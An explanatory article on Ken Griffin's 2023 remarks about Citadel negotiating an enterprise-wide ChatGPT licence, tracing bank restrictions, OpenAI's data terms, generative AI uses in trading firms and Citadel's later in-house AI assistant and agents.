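# Ken Griffin, Citadel and the ChatGPT licence talks of early 2023

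## What did Griffin say Citadel was negotiating in March 2023?

Ken Griffin is the American investor who founded the hedge fund Citadel and the trading firm Citadel Securities. On Tuesday 7 March 2023, he said in a televised Bloomberg interview that his firms were negotiating an enterprise-wide licence for ChatGPT, the chatbot that the AI company OpenAI had released the previous November. Such a licence gives a whole firm access to a software product on negotiated terms, including terms on data. In the two weeks before the interview, journalists had reported that six large banks were keeping staff from using ChatGPT.

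The interview covered much more than ChatGPT. Mandl's (2023) Reuters report led with Griffin's advice that the chair of the Federal Reserve say less, and with his view that the conditions for a recession were falling into place. Other articles mention the licence talks, including one in Business Insider that credits Bloomberg for the news.

### The two firms

Citadel invests clients' money. Griffin founded it in 1990 and runs it. ICE, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, gave his titles as chief executive and co-chief investment officer when it interviewed him. Citadel's flagship fund is Wellington. Advisor Perspectives' *Ken Griffin Ramps Up Credit Bets, Anticipating US Recession* (2023) lists the firm's strategies as equities, fixed income and macro, commodities, quantitative trading and credit. Citadel Securities is a separate company with its own chief executive, Peng Zhao, who appeared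 in the Milken Institute's *A Conversation with Citadel Securities CEO Peng Zhao* in May 2023. It is a market maker, which means it continuously quotes prices at which it will buy and sell securities.

Citadel made a record $16 billion for its investors in 2022, according to Business Insider. Results like that depend on knowing things competitors don't. As much as $8 billion came from commodities trades, which the outlet credited to a team of scientists and analysts who helped the firm spot opportunities.

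### What ChatGPT was at the time

ChatGPT is a form of generative AI, software that produces new text, code or images in response to instructions. It runs on a large language model (LLM), which learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The version Griffin discussed used a model from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 series. According to OpenAI's launch post, the company turned that model into a chatbot by having human trainers hold conversations with it and rank alternative answers, then adjusting the model towards the higher-ranked ones. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-4, in mid-March, about a week after the interview, so the product changed while the talks were presumably still going on.

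Citadel had already encountered AI in the broad sense, because machine learning, the wider family of methods that learn patterns from data, had been part of trading for many years. ChatGPT was new because it was a general tool for words and code that any employee could use by typing a request in plain English. It was believed to have 100 million users by February, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds new data controls to ChatGPT and previews business version* (2023), and Griffin called it the "fastest-growing consumer application in the history of the internet".

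ChatGPT also hallucinated, meaning that it presented false statements as fact. OpenAI had warned at launch that it "sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". ThinkAdvisor (2023) described a bond trader in mainland China who used AI to write routine policy reports, then spent part of the time she had saved checking the facts. A credit analyst told a colleague to stop drafting earnings reports with ChatGPT because the drafts were so bad. An oil trader had a slightly different problem. The trader got a research note on crude that read well but was out of date, because ChatGPT had little information about events after 2021.

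### What he said, and what reporters added

Griffin's own words about the talks are scarce. Business Insider describes the negotiations only in paraphrase. Bloomberg's *Nearly Half of Firms Are Drafting Policies on ChatGPT Use*, published about two weeks later, uses the phrase "enterprise-wide license", but that is also the reporters' wording. The direct quotations are about the technology. "This branch of technology has real impact on our business," Griffin said, before naming some uses, starting with help for the firm's programmers.

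Neither outlet named the other party, a price, a number of users or a target date for signing. OpenAI is the obvious candidate, though Microsoft is conceivable, since it was putting $10 billion into OpenAI and building OpenAI's models into its own software. The two accounts also differ on who the customer was. Business Insider wrote that Griffin's "companies" were in talks, which includes the market maker, while Bloomberg's later piece mentions only Citadel, which it calls a hedge fund giant. A single contract for both firms would fit Business Insider's account, but nobody reported one.

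Neither outlet quotes Griffin as saying that ChatGPT might put together investment portfolios, though the idea is easy to credit to him by mistake. On 22 February, two weeks before the interview, Bloomberg's *JPMorgan reins in workers' use of ChatGPT* (2023) had mentioned a buzz about the chatbot's potential for everything from Shakespearean poems to stock portfolios. The reporter was summarising the general mood, so the remark is no evidence that Citadel wanted a licence in order to let a chatbot pick stocks.

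### What there was to license

On 7 March 2023 OpenAI had no corporate version of ChatGPT on its price list. It offered the free website and, since February, a paid subscription for individuals, ChatGPT Plus. On 1 March it had added access through an application programming interface (API), which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes its ChatGPT and Whisper models available via cloud APIs* (2023) describes as a channel through which programs exchange data and instructions. With an API, a company can build the model into its own interfaces and software, but it has to do that work itself.

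Griffin's firms were negotiating almost six months before OpenAI had a standard contract for corporate customers. On 25 April OpenAI said it was working on ChatGPT Business, a subscription for professionals who needed more control over their data and enterprises that wanted to manage their users, which it hoped to release in the coming months. It launched ChatGPT Enterprise on 28 August. *Introducing ChatGPT Enterprise* (2023) promised that OpenAI would not train its models on customers' data or conversations, and described a console for managing large numbers of staff accounts. OpenAI named the investment firm Carlyle among the early users but not Citadel, though such a list includes only customers who are willing to be named.

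OpenAI's data rules in March 2023 help to explain why a company would negotiate a licence. Under the terms of use that OpenAI (2023) dated 14 March, a week after the interview, it could use what people typed into its non-API services, including ChatGPT, to develop and improve those services unless users opted out. For the API, OpenAI announced on 1 March, in *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, that it would no longer use customers' data for training unless they opted in. It would keep the data for 30 days by default, with stricter options for customers who needed them.

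Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later gave CNBC the reason, in a passage that Slashdot reproduced: "Customers clearly want us not to train on their data". According to the same passage, the new protection covered only API customers. A hedge fund analyst who used ChatGPT in a browser came under the consumer rules.

That leaves two plausible readings of "enterprise-wide licence". Citadel may have wanted the ordinary ChatGPT website for all its staff, with API-style promises about data, which is roughly what ChatGPT Enterprise became. Or it may have wanted a large API contract and planned to build its own tools. OpenAI was already offering API customers "dedicated instances", which reserved computing capacity for a single customer and let that customer stay on a fixed version of the model.

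Under the second reading, price is unlikely to have been the main obstacle. OpenAI estimated that dedicated capacity could start to pay for itself above roughly 450 million tokens a day, a token being a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. That volume cost $900 a day at the list price of $0.002 per thousand tokens. A firm that had just made its clients $16 billion would not have spent long negotiating over that amount, and the terms on data seem a more likely subject for the talks.

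### Why a trading firm would want its own terms

A prompt, the text a user types in, goes to another company's servers. A programmer who wants help with faulty trading code has to paste in the code, and an analyst who wants a summary of an unpublished research memo has to upload the memo. Even a question on its own can reveal what the user is interested in. Michael Schrage, a research fellow at the MIT Sloan School, made this point about banks in *A major bank has banned ChatGPT* (Estrada, 2023). He said that prompts with too much detail might reveal things a bank or its clients would rather keep private, and he thought OpenAI was probably tracking how specific prompts were, much as search companies know what people search for. He was guessing, and said he did not know how OpenAI handled prompts. A customer who doesn't know either has good reason to want a contract that specifies it.

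Fortune (2023), reporting in May on Apple's restrictions, noted that OpenAI also warned users against uploading anything confidential or sensitive. Amazon had told its employees much the same in January.

OpenAI's later standard contract suggests what a careful buyer would have asked for. OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), dated the day ChatGPT Enterprise launched, treat both the customer's prompts and the model's answers as the customer's confidential information. OpenAI promises not to use them to improve its services and to delete them within 30 days of the contract's end, unless the law requires it to keep them. The customer owns the output and is responsible for checking its accuracy.

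Even these terms might not have satisfied a hedge fund, because they cap each side's total liability at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If a leak exposed a profitable strategy, the loss could be many times any plausible subscription fee. A large trading firm would therefore have had reasons to negotiate in August too, and in March it had no standard text to start from.

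### The banks that said no

JPMorgan was the first big bank reported to have restricted ChatGPT. Bloomberg reported on 22 February that it had curbed the tool for staff across the firm, and CBS News' *JPMorgan Chase bars employees from using ChatGPT* confirmed this through its own source. On 24 February, Bloomberg Law's *Wall Street Banks Are Cracking Down on AI-Powered ChatGPT* (2023) added Bank of America, Citigroup, Deutsche Bank, Goldman Sachs and Wells Fargo to the list of banks restricting it.

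Some of these decisions were less deliberate than the word "ban" suggests. No particular incident prompted JPMorgan's restriction, which Bloomberg's source described as part of the bank's normal controls on third-party software. Business Insider's *Goldman Sachs and Citi are reportedly restricting employees' use of ChatGPT* (2023) reported that Citigroup's block was an automatic one of the same kind. It also cited a more specific explanation from the Telegraph, that JPMorgan feared action by regulators if staff shared sensitive financial information with the chatbot. Bank of America named ChatGPT and WhatsApp in a routine reminder about unauthorised apps.

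The WhatsApp comparison explains a good deal. Over 2021 and 2022, US regulators had imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on a dozen banks for their employees' unauthorised use of private messaging services. A compliance department would have seen a similar risk in a new website where staff could type in anything, including client business. Hostility to AI is a poor explanation, at least for JPMorgan, which, as Estrada noted, had recently come first among 23 large banks in an index of AI maturity from the data firm Evident.

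Seen this way, the gap between Citadel and the banks is narrower than it appeared in the headlines. The banks were blocking an outside product they had not approved, while Citadel was negotiating terms on which it could approve one. A firm can do both at once, and neither Business Insider nor Bloomberg reported whether Citadel let its staff use the public website during the talks. Bloomberg's evidence that Citadel had "embraced" the chatbot was the negotiation and Griffin's enthusiasm. Citadel and the banks still differed in attitude, since Griffin was willing to say on television that he wanted the tool, while JPMorgan declined to comment on its policy.

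Outright bans were rare among employers in general. Bloomberg reported the results of a survey of human resources leaders by the consulting firm Gartner on 20 March, according to PYMNTS's *Nearly Half of HR Execs Want to Police ChatGPT*. In the survey, 48% were working on guidance for staff, 34% had no plans to issue any, and 3% had banned chatbots for business purposes, according to HCAMag's *One-half of HR leaders rolling out ChatGPT guidelines*. A Gartner analyst suggested that some of the 34% thought issuing guidance was the job of the legal or IT department.

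Some employees were already using AI tools without waiting for the guidance. In a separate survey of 11,793 professionals by Fishbowl, a workplace social network, 43% said they used AI tools for work tasks, and 68% of those had not told their boss. Blocking ChatGPT on the office network does little to prevent this, because employees can use their own devices. ThinkAdvisor described a salesperson at a US bank who had looked up a client with ChatGPT on his personal device.

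## What did Griffin think generative AI was good for in 2023?

In the March interview Griffin named three uses for the technology behind ChatGPT: helping Citadel's developers write better code, translating software between programming languages, and analysing the kinds of information the firm analyses in its ordinary business. Doherty and Marques also quoted his prediction in *Citadel Negotiating Enterprise-Wide ChatGPT License, Griffin Says* that the tool would take over "an enormous amount of work that's done today by people". He did not say when this would happen, and the reporters added that it was still unclear how either of his firms would use ChatGPT.

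All three uses are work that Citadel was already paying people to do.

### Writing code

A developer describes in English what a program should do, and the model returns a draft. Suppose the developer wants a function that calculates the average price a fund paid for a stock. If the fund bought 100 shares at $10 and 900 at $11, the right answer is $10.90, because most of the shares cost $11. A faulty draft might add the two prices, divide by two and return $10.50. It would run without an error message, so the developer still has to know what the answer should be, even though the model saves some typing. The developer can also paste in the faulty version and ask the model what is wrong with it.

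Other funds were trying this by the summer. On 1 June Bloomberg published Lee and Kishan (2023), *Hedge funds are using ChatGPT to do all their mundane grunt work*, though the title overstates what the article shows. Campbell & Co., a fund that trades by systematic rules, had spent months experimenting with the technology to write boilerplate, the standard code that programs need over and over. Its chief executive, Kevin Cole, called the tools "very strong for code completion, editing, finding errors and fixing bugs", but wanted a person to stay involved. Peter Cotton, the chief data scientist at Intech Investment Management, tested ChatGPT and said it had dramatically changed his whole workflow.

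### Translating code

A firm may want to translate a program because few of its staff still know the old language, or because a researcher's prototype is too slow for live trading. But the same line can mean different things in two languages, so a translation that copies it can look right and still change the result. For example, 7 / 2 gives 3.5 in Python but 3 in Java, which drops the remainder when dividing one whole number by another.

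Models were bad at translating code between programming languages in 2023. *Lost in Translation* (Pan, Sankar and colleagues, 2023) tested seven models on 1,700 pieces of code in five languages, and counted a translation as correct only if it compiled, ran and passed the existing tests. GPT-4 did best, averaging 47.3% correct across five collections of code. It scored 82% on the short programs in one collection, but only 8.1% on two real open-source projects, where it correctly translated three very simple files out of 37. The other six models translated none of those files correctly. The GPT-3.5 model that Griffin was discussing in March was presumably no better than GPT-4.

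So this item on his list was a forecast, and a fairly good one. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reported in 2026 that Morgan Stanley had used its own generative AI platform to convert more than 17 million lines of old code into modern languages such as Java and Python, which by the bank's count saved over a million hours of manual coding. But Gartner warned in June 2026 that more than 70% of that year's attempts to move software off mainframe computers would fail, because technology leaders overestimated what generative AI could do with old systems.

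### Analysing information

"Analysing information" could describe nearly everything a hedge fund does, but Lee and Kishan's article gives some more concrete examples. Economists call a central bank statement hawkish if it points towards higher interest rates and dovish if it points towards lower ones. Anyone who follows the subject can easily tell that "Further increases may be needed" is hawkish, but a fund that wants to score twenty years of statements from a dozen central banks needs a machine. Researchers at the Federal Reserve found that ChatGPT sorted such sentences better than older models like Google's BERT. In a University of Chicago paper, ChatGPT's summaries of bloated company disclosures helped to explain how the share price then moved.

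The funds described more modest uses. Campbell was using the technology to summarise its internal research. At Man Group, one of the world's largest hedge fund companies, Rob Furdak said ChatGPT could review a stack of academic papers on a topic, detect basic patterns in data and suggest other hypotheses to look into. The firm was also considering using it to explain a fund's performance to clients. Many of these were possible uses and came with no figures for time saved, and Campbell said the technology had not yet changed how the fund invested.

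Two problems stood in the way of more serious use. First, ChatGPT could give different answers to the same prompt. If it scored a sentence as hawkish one day and neutral the next, the change might mean nothing. Second, Cole worried about secrecy when sending queries to OpenAI's servers, so Campbell also tried a weaker open-source model that it could run on its own systems. Citadel's licence talks may have been an attempt to avoid choosing between secrecy and a stronger model.

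### Why he doubted machine learning over long horizons

Griffin spoke to students at MIT in April, in a conversation with Bryan Landman, a senior researcher at Citadel. According to MIT News' *Success at the intersection of technology and finance*, he said machine learning had a real application in market making because there was so much data, but that it "starts to break down" on problems with longer time horizons. He said it was less helpful than one would want in the part of Citadel that picks stocks by studying companies, "because the underlying systems are not stationary".

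A model needs many past examples to make good forecasts, and the pattern it learns from them must still hold when someone uses the forecasts.

A market maker can have data that is both plentiful and recent. Suppose it wants to predict the price of a share ten seconds from now. The US stock market is open for six and a half hours a day, or 2,340 ten-second stretches, which gives about 590,000 examples a year for a single stock. If the pattern changes, the firm can throw out everything older than a month and still have more than 40,000 examples.

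Suppose an investor wants to predict how a retailer's shares will do over the next year. Thirty years of history contain thirty separate one-year periods. Adding other retailers helps less than it seems to, because they all went through the same booms and recessions. Going further back adds examples, but they come from an economy that no longer exists. A system is non-stationary when the relationship between what an investor can measure and what happens next changes over time, so old examples become misleading.

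Griffin illustrated this well in a talk at Goldman Sachs the following month. (Goldman Sachs (2023) dates the talk to 18 May 2023. The cover of the transcript, *Ken Griffin, CEO of Citadel*, misdates it to 2022, before ChatGPT existed.) He asked how many retailers had a mobile strategy in about 2006, and said that probably none did. Then the iPhone arrived, and by 2023 a retailer without a mobile strategy was, in his view, hardly in business. A model trained on retailers up to 2006 could not have learned the value of a mobile strategy, however many retailers its data covered.

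Later research mostly supports him. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits a model's forecasting error into three parts: the model may be too simple to capture the real pattern, it may have too few examples to learn from, and its examples may be out of date. A more complex model reduces the first error but needs more examples, and getting them from a longer history makes the third error worse.

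The proposed remedy is a procedure that chooses the model and the length of history together and keeps adjusting both. On 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016, it improved forecast accuracy by 14% over the best method with a fixed length of history. That only brought the R² to 0.049, where 0 is no better than always forecasting a return of zero and 1 is perfect. In the recession of 1990, the methods with medium and long histories did worse than the zero forecast, while the adaptive procedure did slightly better than it. "Starts to break down" seems a fair description of that, though a firm that adapts well can recover some of the loss.

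This argument applies to models that forecast markets from past market data, so it has little bearing on ChatGPT. A language model can summarise a company's annual report without forecasting anything. Griffin did extend his doubts to generative AI at Goldman, where he said it would remain unable to understand how businesses evolve, but his reason was different. His stock pickers learn from talking to chief executives. He learned less from credit card data on a few million Americans, with all its sampling bias, than from a conversation about a new product that was about to take market share.

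That is a good argument against credit card data but a weaker one against a language model, which can read a transcript of the conversation.

### Could ChatGPT replace a lawyer?

At MIT Griffin was much bolder about office work. For most routine commercial legal documents, he said, "ChatGPT will do a better job writing a lease than a young lawyer". He said this was the first time technology had put traditionally white-collar jobs at risk. At Goldman in May he imagined ChatGPT writing a bond prospectus, the legal document that describes a bond to investors, and joked that law firms disliked the idea while bond issuers liked it. He compared the possible damage to parts of the white-collar workforce with what trade with China had done to one-factory towns.

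Griffin sounded quite different on 6 June, when he told interns in Fort Lauderdale that the AI community was making a "terrible mistake" with its "hype on the near-term implications of generative A.I.", Shin (2023) reported in Fortune. To technology executives who expected it to eliminate millions of white-collar jobs, he replied, "Not that fast". He said some professions can live with errors, but lawyers and people in finance have to be really accurate.

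Griffin thought that ChatGPT would write a better routine lease than a young lawyer, but also that lawyers were safe because they have to be accurate. The word "routine" partly reconciles these views. A routine lease consists mostly of standard clauses plus names, dates and a rent, which leaves the model little to invent. A senior colleague would also normally check a young lawyer's draft. A court brief is harder because it depends on citations to real cases. Shin suggested that Griffin may have been thinking of a lawyer who had recently used AI to prepare a brief and found out in court that it cited cases that did not exist.

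But "routine" describes only the documents ChatGPT can draft, and Griffin was also talking about jobs. If young lawyers spend most of their time on routine documents, a tool that writes better ones threatens their jobs even if it can never be trusted with a brief. Griffin made that connection in April, when he mentioned the lease and then immediately turned to jobs at risk. His May example, a bond prospectus, is even harder to reconcile with the June talk, because investors rely on a prospectus and an error in one can lead to a lawsuit.

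Timing explains more. He gave no date when he spoke of the lease in April, he described the prospectus as something for "a day" in the future, and in June he was attacking claims about the near term. He may have expected the same changes all along and grown impatient with people who said they were imminent. According to an undated Citadel summary of a discussion he gave at MIT, AI could transform finance, "but not as quickly or profoundly as people think". Even so, students who heard him in April would have left more worried about white-collar jobs than the interns did in June, unless the interns were programmers.

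"Programming is going to be a big target for generative A.I.," he told them, and the days of getting by as a good programmer were numbered. This seems to conflict with the point about accuracy, since an error in trading code can be very expensive. Shin's article gives no explanation from Griffin, but a likely one is that mistakes in code are easier to catch than an invented court case, which looks real until somebody looks it up. Of the failed translations that Pan and colleagues sorted by type of error, 78% did not compile, so a programmer would have found out at once.

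Another 13% of the failures ran to the end but gave wrong results, like the $10.50 average. Griffin advised software engineers to get close to the problems their programs are meant to solve. An engineer who understands how funds buy shares is more likely to notice that the average should have been $10.90.

### The 5 to 10% estimate

In an interview on 14 September, which CNBC (2023) transcribed, Griffin said Citadel was already using generative AI in coding and that it had "probably improved the productivity of our software engineers by 5 to 10%". He did not name the product. He said this meant Citadel needed 5 to 10% fewer engineers, but that the firm was growing fast enough to keep its headcount unchanged. He thought other firms would cut their teams.

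His arithmetic is slightly off. If 100 engineers each become 10% more productive, the same work takes 100 divided by 1.1, or about 91 engineers, a cut of 9%. A gain of 5% gives a cut of just under 5%. The difference hardly matters here, but it increases with the size of the gain. A 50% improvement would cut the staff needed by a third. Citadel and Citadel Securities together employed several hundred software engineers, according to MIT News. If the number was 500 and the estimate applied to all of them, the tools were doing the work of 24 to 45 people. Headcount would stay the same if the firms wanted 5 to 10% more software, which isn't much for a growing business.

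The estimate is hard to assess. It was Griffin's own, he hedged it with "probably", and he did not say how anyone had measured it. Productivity could mean lines of code, finished tasks, hours saved or how engineers feel about their work. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 different measures in research on AI coding assistants. A typical study used about five.

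Measured results also vary widely. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises the main experiments. In one, developers with an AI assistant finished a JavaScript task 55.8% faster than those without. A trial with 4,867 developers at several large companies found an average gain of 26%, mostly among junior staff. In a third, AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 19% on their own projects, although they believed they had gone faster. If Griffin's figure came from asking Citadel's engineers how much the tools helped, it could be wrong even about whether they made the work faster.

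Still, 5 to 10% is a believable figure for 2023. Engineers spend only part of their time writing new code. If that takes a fifth of the week and a tool halves it, the same work takes 10% less time overall. Griffin would give a higher estimate in 2026.

He expected the effect on the rest of the economy to be "very uneven". Call centres would change completely, with a human-sounding voice in a data centre answering customers instead of people. He also mentioned the Hollywood strike then under way, which he thought was really about how many people it takes to make a film. For most people, though, he thought generative AI would be one more productivity tool, like Microsoft Word and Excel some twenty years earlier.

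That sounds more modest than the "enormous amount of work" he had talked about in March, but both can be true, since spreadsheets also took over a lot of work that people had done by hand. The comparison implies that AI would give Citadel only a limited advantage. Its competitors could buy Excel too, and Campbell and Man Group were already trying out the same kind of AI.

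## Did Citadel get the licence, and how has it used generative AI since?

No known public statement by Citadel, Citadel Securities or OpenAI confirms that the ChatGPT talks led to a contract. Fortune still described the talks as under way in June 2023, three months after Griffin mentioned them, but it may only have been repeating the March report.

Citadel may have got the licence without announcing it, since a hedge fund has little reason to publicise its software contracts. The talks may also have become unnecessary in August 2023, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise with standard terms that any company could sign.

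In May 2025, Umesh Subramanian, then Citadel's chief technology officer, joked that "Ken Griffin uses ChatGPT," according to eFinancialCareers' *Citadel's CTO says AI won't generate lasting alpha for hedge funds*. The remark doesn't confirm that Citadel got the licence, because Griffin could have been using the free website.

Some reports went further than the facts. Within two weeks of the interview, Bloomberg wrote that Citadel had "embraced" the chatbot. InvestorPlace's *Citadel and Ken Griffin Are Betting Big on ChatGPT* has a bold headline, but the article says only that the two firms were "looking to secure a license". *Why Citadel's new license to use OpenAI's ChatGPT*, on a website called CCAI, treats the deal as done and discusses what it means for the investment industry.

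The same site advertises a "CCAI robot" that supposedly trades automatically, monitors the user's health and manages a smart home. CCAI says Citadel Securities and OpenAI developed it together, but nobody else has reported such a partnership, and there is no sign that either company was involved. That is reason to be wary of the site's offer of automated trading.

### The Citadel AI Assistant

The hedge fund's best-documented use of generative AI is a chatbot for its own staff. Subramanian described the Citadel AI Assistant at a Reuters conference in New York on 3 December 2025, after the firm had spent about a year rolling it out. (Citadel's engineers were already using generative AI for coding by September 2023.)

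Vinn reports in *Citadel debuts new AI tool for equities investors, CTO Subramanian says* that the firm trained the chatbot on company transcripts, regulatory filings, brokers' research and its own investment strategies. "Trained" may be a loose description, because Subramanian's account is consistent with two methods. A firm can adjust a model by training it on documents, or it can leave the model unchanged and use software to find relevant passages in the documents and add them to the user's question. The second method is more practical for a filing published that morning.

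The assistant points out risks and compiles research and reading lists suited to an investor's portfolio. Subramanian had explained the need for it in May, saying that a portfolio manager covering 50 to 80 stocks was "bombarded with news, filings, transcripts, research articles". US companies normally hold an earnings call every quarter, so the transcripts alone come to 200 to 320 a year, most of them arriving in a few busy weeks. He also thought people would rather ask a question than "click, click, click".

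He told Vinn that nearly all of Citadel's equities investors used the assistant regularly. The firm doesn't require them to, according to Business Insider's *Citadel's stockpickers have a new AI sidekick* (2025). The figure is more impressive without a mandate, but "regularly" could mean hourly or weekly, and investors may feel pressure to use a tool that all their colleagues use.

Citadel leaves the investment decision to people. AI Street's *Citadel reveals AI assistant* quotes Subramanian as saying, "We don't want PMs [portfolio managers] offloading their human investment judgment to AI." So a manager might ask the assistant which of her companies mentioned weak demand in China this quarter, but should decide for herself whether to sell them.

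In May he had also ruled AI out for regulatory work and for trade matching (checking that both sides recorded the same trade). He thought it suited questions with a "probabilistic range of acceptable answers". One wrong digit makes a trade record wrong, while a reading list can leave out a good article and still be useful.

By October 2026 some of Citadel's investment teams had built AI versions of themselves that could do research independently, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance*. These are AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a task of several steps and check their own work. Andrew Janian, who had succeeded Subramanian, said the firm had strict controls to stop agents from operating outside designated environments. (Hedgeweek calls Janian the interim chief technology officer. Citadel's *Andrew Janian* lists him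 as a senior adviser who used to hold that post.)

Citadel still wanted its stock pickers to form their own investment theses, using AI to challenge their ideas and prepare for meetings. That boundary is harder to keep with an agent than with a chatbot. An agent that researches a company by itself has to decide which facts matter, so a manager who reads only its summary has left some of the judgment to the agent.

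### Which model does Citadel use?

Neither Subramanian nor Janian is on record as naming the model behind the assistant. The only supplier anyone at the hedge fund is known to have named is Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI that makes the Claude models. Bacudo (2026), in *Anthropic launches AI agents for financial services*, quotes Atte Lahtiranta, Citadel's head of core engineering, on Claude for Excel, which lets people use the model inside a spreadsheet. He said analysts were using it to "build and update coverage models", spreadsheets that forecast a company's sales and profits, and to test their work. He also spoke of a "step-change in efficiency", but he gave no figures and was endorsing the product for its launch.

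Citadel has not necessarily chosen Anthropic over OpenAI, since large firms often buy from several suppliers. Carlyle, for example, was one of the customers OpenAI named when it launched ChatGPT Enterprise in 2023, and in Bacudo's article Carlyle calls Claude a key part of its AI technology.

### What the market maker was doing

Citadel Securities also told founders and investors that it wanted to license software from, or buy stakes in, startups working on large language models, according to two people with knowledge of the conversations who spoke to The Information. One of them said the firm hoped to learn things that might lead to new trading strategies. That aim is more ambitious than any of the three uses Griffin listed in March 2023, but there is no public evidence that the conversations led to a deal or a new strategy.

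*Citadel Securities, Two Sigma and Bridgewater Detail AI Use Cases* (Robinson, 2026) gives the most detailed account of AI at Citadel Securities. It describes an October talk by João Wenzel, the firm's chief operating officer for AI, about a system that looks for internal projects heading for trouble. The system combines official progress reports with Slack messages, meeting notes and code changes. Several specialist agents each read part of the material and other agents review their findings, which produced more than twice as many useful updates as having one model read everything once.

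Wenzel's team tested the system on three years of past records. Of 100 green-rated projects that the system flagged, 18 turned yellow or red within three months, compared with 10 of 100 green projects it did not flag. Flagged projects were nearly twice as likely to worsen, but 82 of the 100 stayed green. If these figures are actual counts rather than percentages, the evidence is thin, because a gap that large would turn up by chance about one time in ten even if the flags were worthless.

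### Balyasny and the banks

Balyasny Asset Management, which has about 180 investment teams, is a public example of a hedge fund firm using OpenAI's models. It set up a central AI team in late 2022, a few months before Griffin's interview, which grew to 20 people. According to OpenAI's *How Balyasny Asset Management built an AI research engine* (2026), the team tests every model on more than 12 measures, including forecasting accuracy and arithmetic, before anyone relies on it. In March 2026, the firm's research system used both OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and internal models, choosing whichever did best on each task.

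About 95% of Balyasny's investment teams were using the system. An agent that analyses central bank speeches had cut the time for one kind of economic analysis from two days to around 30 minutes.

Another agent estimates the chance that an announced takeover will go through. Suppose a bidder offers $50 a share, the shares trade at $47, and they would fall to $35 if the deal collapsed. At $47 a buyer breaks even if the deal has an 80% chance, since 0.8 × $50 + 0.2 × $35 = $47. If the true chance is 90%, the shares are worth $48.50, so a fund should buy them. The agent updates its estimate whenever a new filing or press release comes in. Analysts used to do this with spreadsheets and manual alerts.

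Chowdhry's later and broader figure, in *Balyasny Asset Management*, is that 97% of all employees use Balyasny's internal AI platform, which also covers software development and back-office work. This doesn't mean that 97% of them have ChatGPT accounts. Both percentages come from companies with an interest in looking successful, and neither account covers the system's effect on investment returns.

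Citadel's stock pickers seem to have adopted AI much as Balyasny's have. Balyasny may be moving AI closer to trading. McMurray reported in *Balyasny reshuffled its applied AI team* that the firm's head of applied AI research became head of "autonomous strategies" in its stock-picking business in October 2026. McMurray guessed that the job was to turn analysts' research into trading algorithms, but Balyasny did not comment.

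Banks that restricted ChatGPT in February 2023 have since adopted generative AI too. In May 2026, The Standard's *Anthropic deepens finance push with 10 new AI agents for banks insurers* named Goldman Sachs and Citi as adopters of Anthropic's technology. Citi built Claude into an internal platform for its software developers. In Anthropic's *Claude for financial services*, the bank listed the model's planning and coding abilities, safety and reliability among its reasons. Help for programmers was also the first use Griffin had named on television. Citi had no earlier judgement of the technology to reverse, because its 2023 block had been automatic.

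### Does an edge disappear once everyone can buy it?

Subramanian argued at the Milken Institute's conference in May 2025 that AI would not be a source of enduring alpha, the return a fund earns above the market's. If an AI made trading decisions and could reliably test them on past data, he said, "everyone would know what it would do", and alpha would come from the people still innovating at the "frontier".

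This works only if a fund's rivals can get an AI that is about as good, their AI reaches about the same conclusions, and the profit disappears when many funds act on those conclusions.

The claim about vanishing profit is the safest. Suppose an AI reads a filing and works out that a $100 share is worth $104. The only fund with the AI can buy near $100 and wait for the price to rise. If twenty funds have it, they bid the price up to nearly $104, and the slower ones earn almost nothing.

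Rivals can get the same models. Walleye Capital, a hedge fund, says all 400 of its staff use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Millennium, one of Citadel's largest competitors, uses Claude widely and is developing a "digital risk analyst" with Anthropic. Computing power is less evenly spread, and *Citadel's Ken Griffin* (Lyudvig, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Griffin was calling it a critical competitive advantage. But rivals can buy computing power too, so it might give Citadel a lasting edge over a small fund but is unlikely to give it one over Millennium.

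The same model gives different answers when it reads different documents, which weakens the assumption that everyone's AI would reach the same conclusions. Robinson reports that the hedge fund Bridgewater lets its agents search more than 100 million documents from 135 outside sources. A rival could license many of those, but not Bridgewater's internal research and discussions, which the agents also use. Citadel's assistant likewise draws on the firm's own strategies. Subramanian could fairly reply that the alpha then comes from the data, but an archive is worth a lot more once a machine can read all of it. A fund with good private data could therefore profit from AI for as long as the data stayed private.

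Differences in skill cause a similar problem for him. Citadel's *Umesh Subramanian at Enterprise Data + Tech Summit* quotes him calling AI "a force multiplier, not a leveler" in October 2025. Suppose one manager finds ten good investments a year, another finds five, and AI lets each find 20% more. They now find twelve and six, so the gap has grown from five to six. If AI works like that, a fund with better managers gains more from the same tool than its rivals do, for as long as its managers stay better. By December he was close to saying this: "how you use it will drive performance".

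He may be wrong that AI multiplies skill. In the trial of AI coding tools at several large companies, mostly junior staff gained, as would be expected if AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger workers. Picking stocks may be different, but he offered no measurements.

Griffin's own best anecdote also weakens his argument. When Google released TensorFlow, its free machine learning software, Citadel "within like a week" had "put that to use to make money", he said. Anyone could have downloaded it, so Citadel's advantage was speed, and a firm that is quick every time could turn many short-lived edges into a lasting one. That would depend on having the right people. He said in May 2025 that Citadel would hire AI specialists only "at the small margin", but by September 2026 it was looking for quantitative researchers in AI laboratories, according to Hedgeweek's *Citadel targets AI researchers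 in quant team expansion push*.

Bridgewater sounded more optimistic. In March 2025, two months before Subramanian made his argument, its chief executive said that the technology had generated "unique alpha that is uncorrelated to what our humans do", as AI Street reported. If that is true, AI can find profits that people miss, but the claim doesn't show that those profits will last. Bridgewater also has an incentive to impress investors.

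Citadel's results don't settle the matter either. In 2025, when nearly all the firm's equities investors had come to use the assistant, its Wellington fund returned 10.2%, less than its peers, according to Business Insider's *Citadel's Umesh Subramanian is out as CTO after 7 years*. Butcher reports in *Citadel is hedge fund of the year, again* that Citadel made 15.3% after fees in the year to the end of October 2026, against 5.7% at Millennium.

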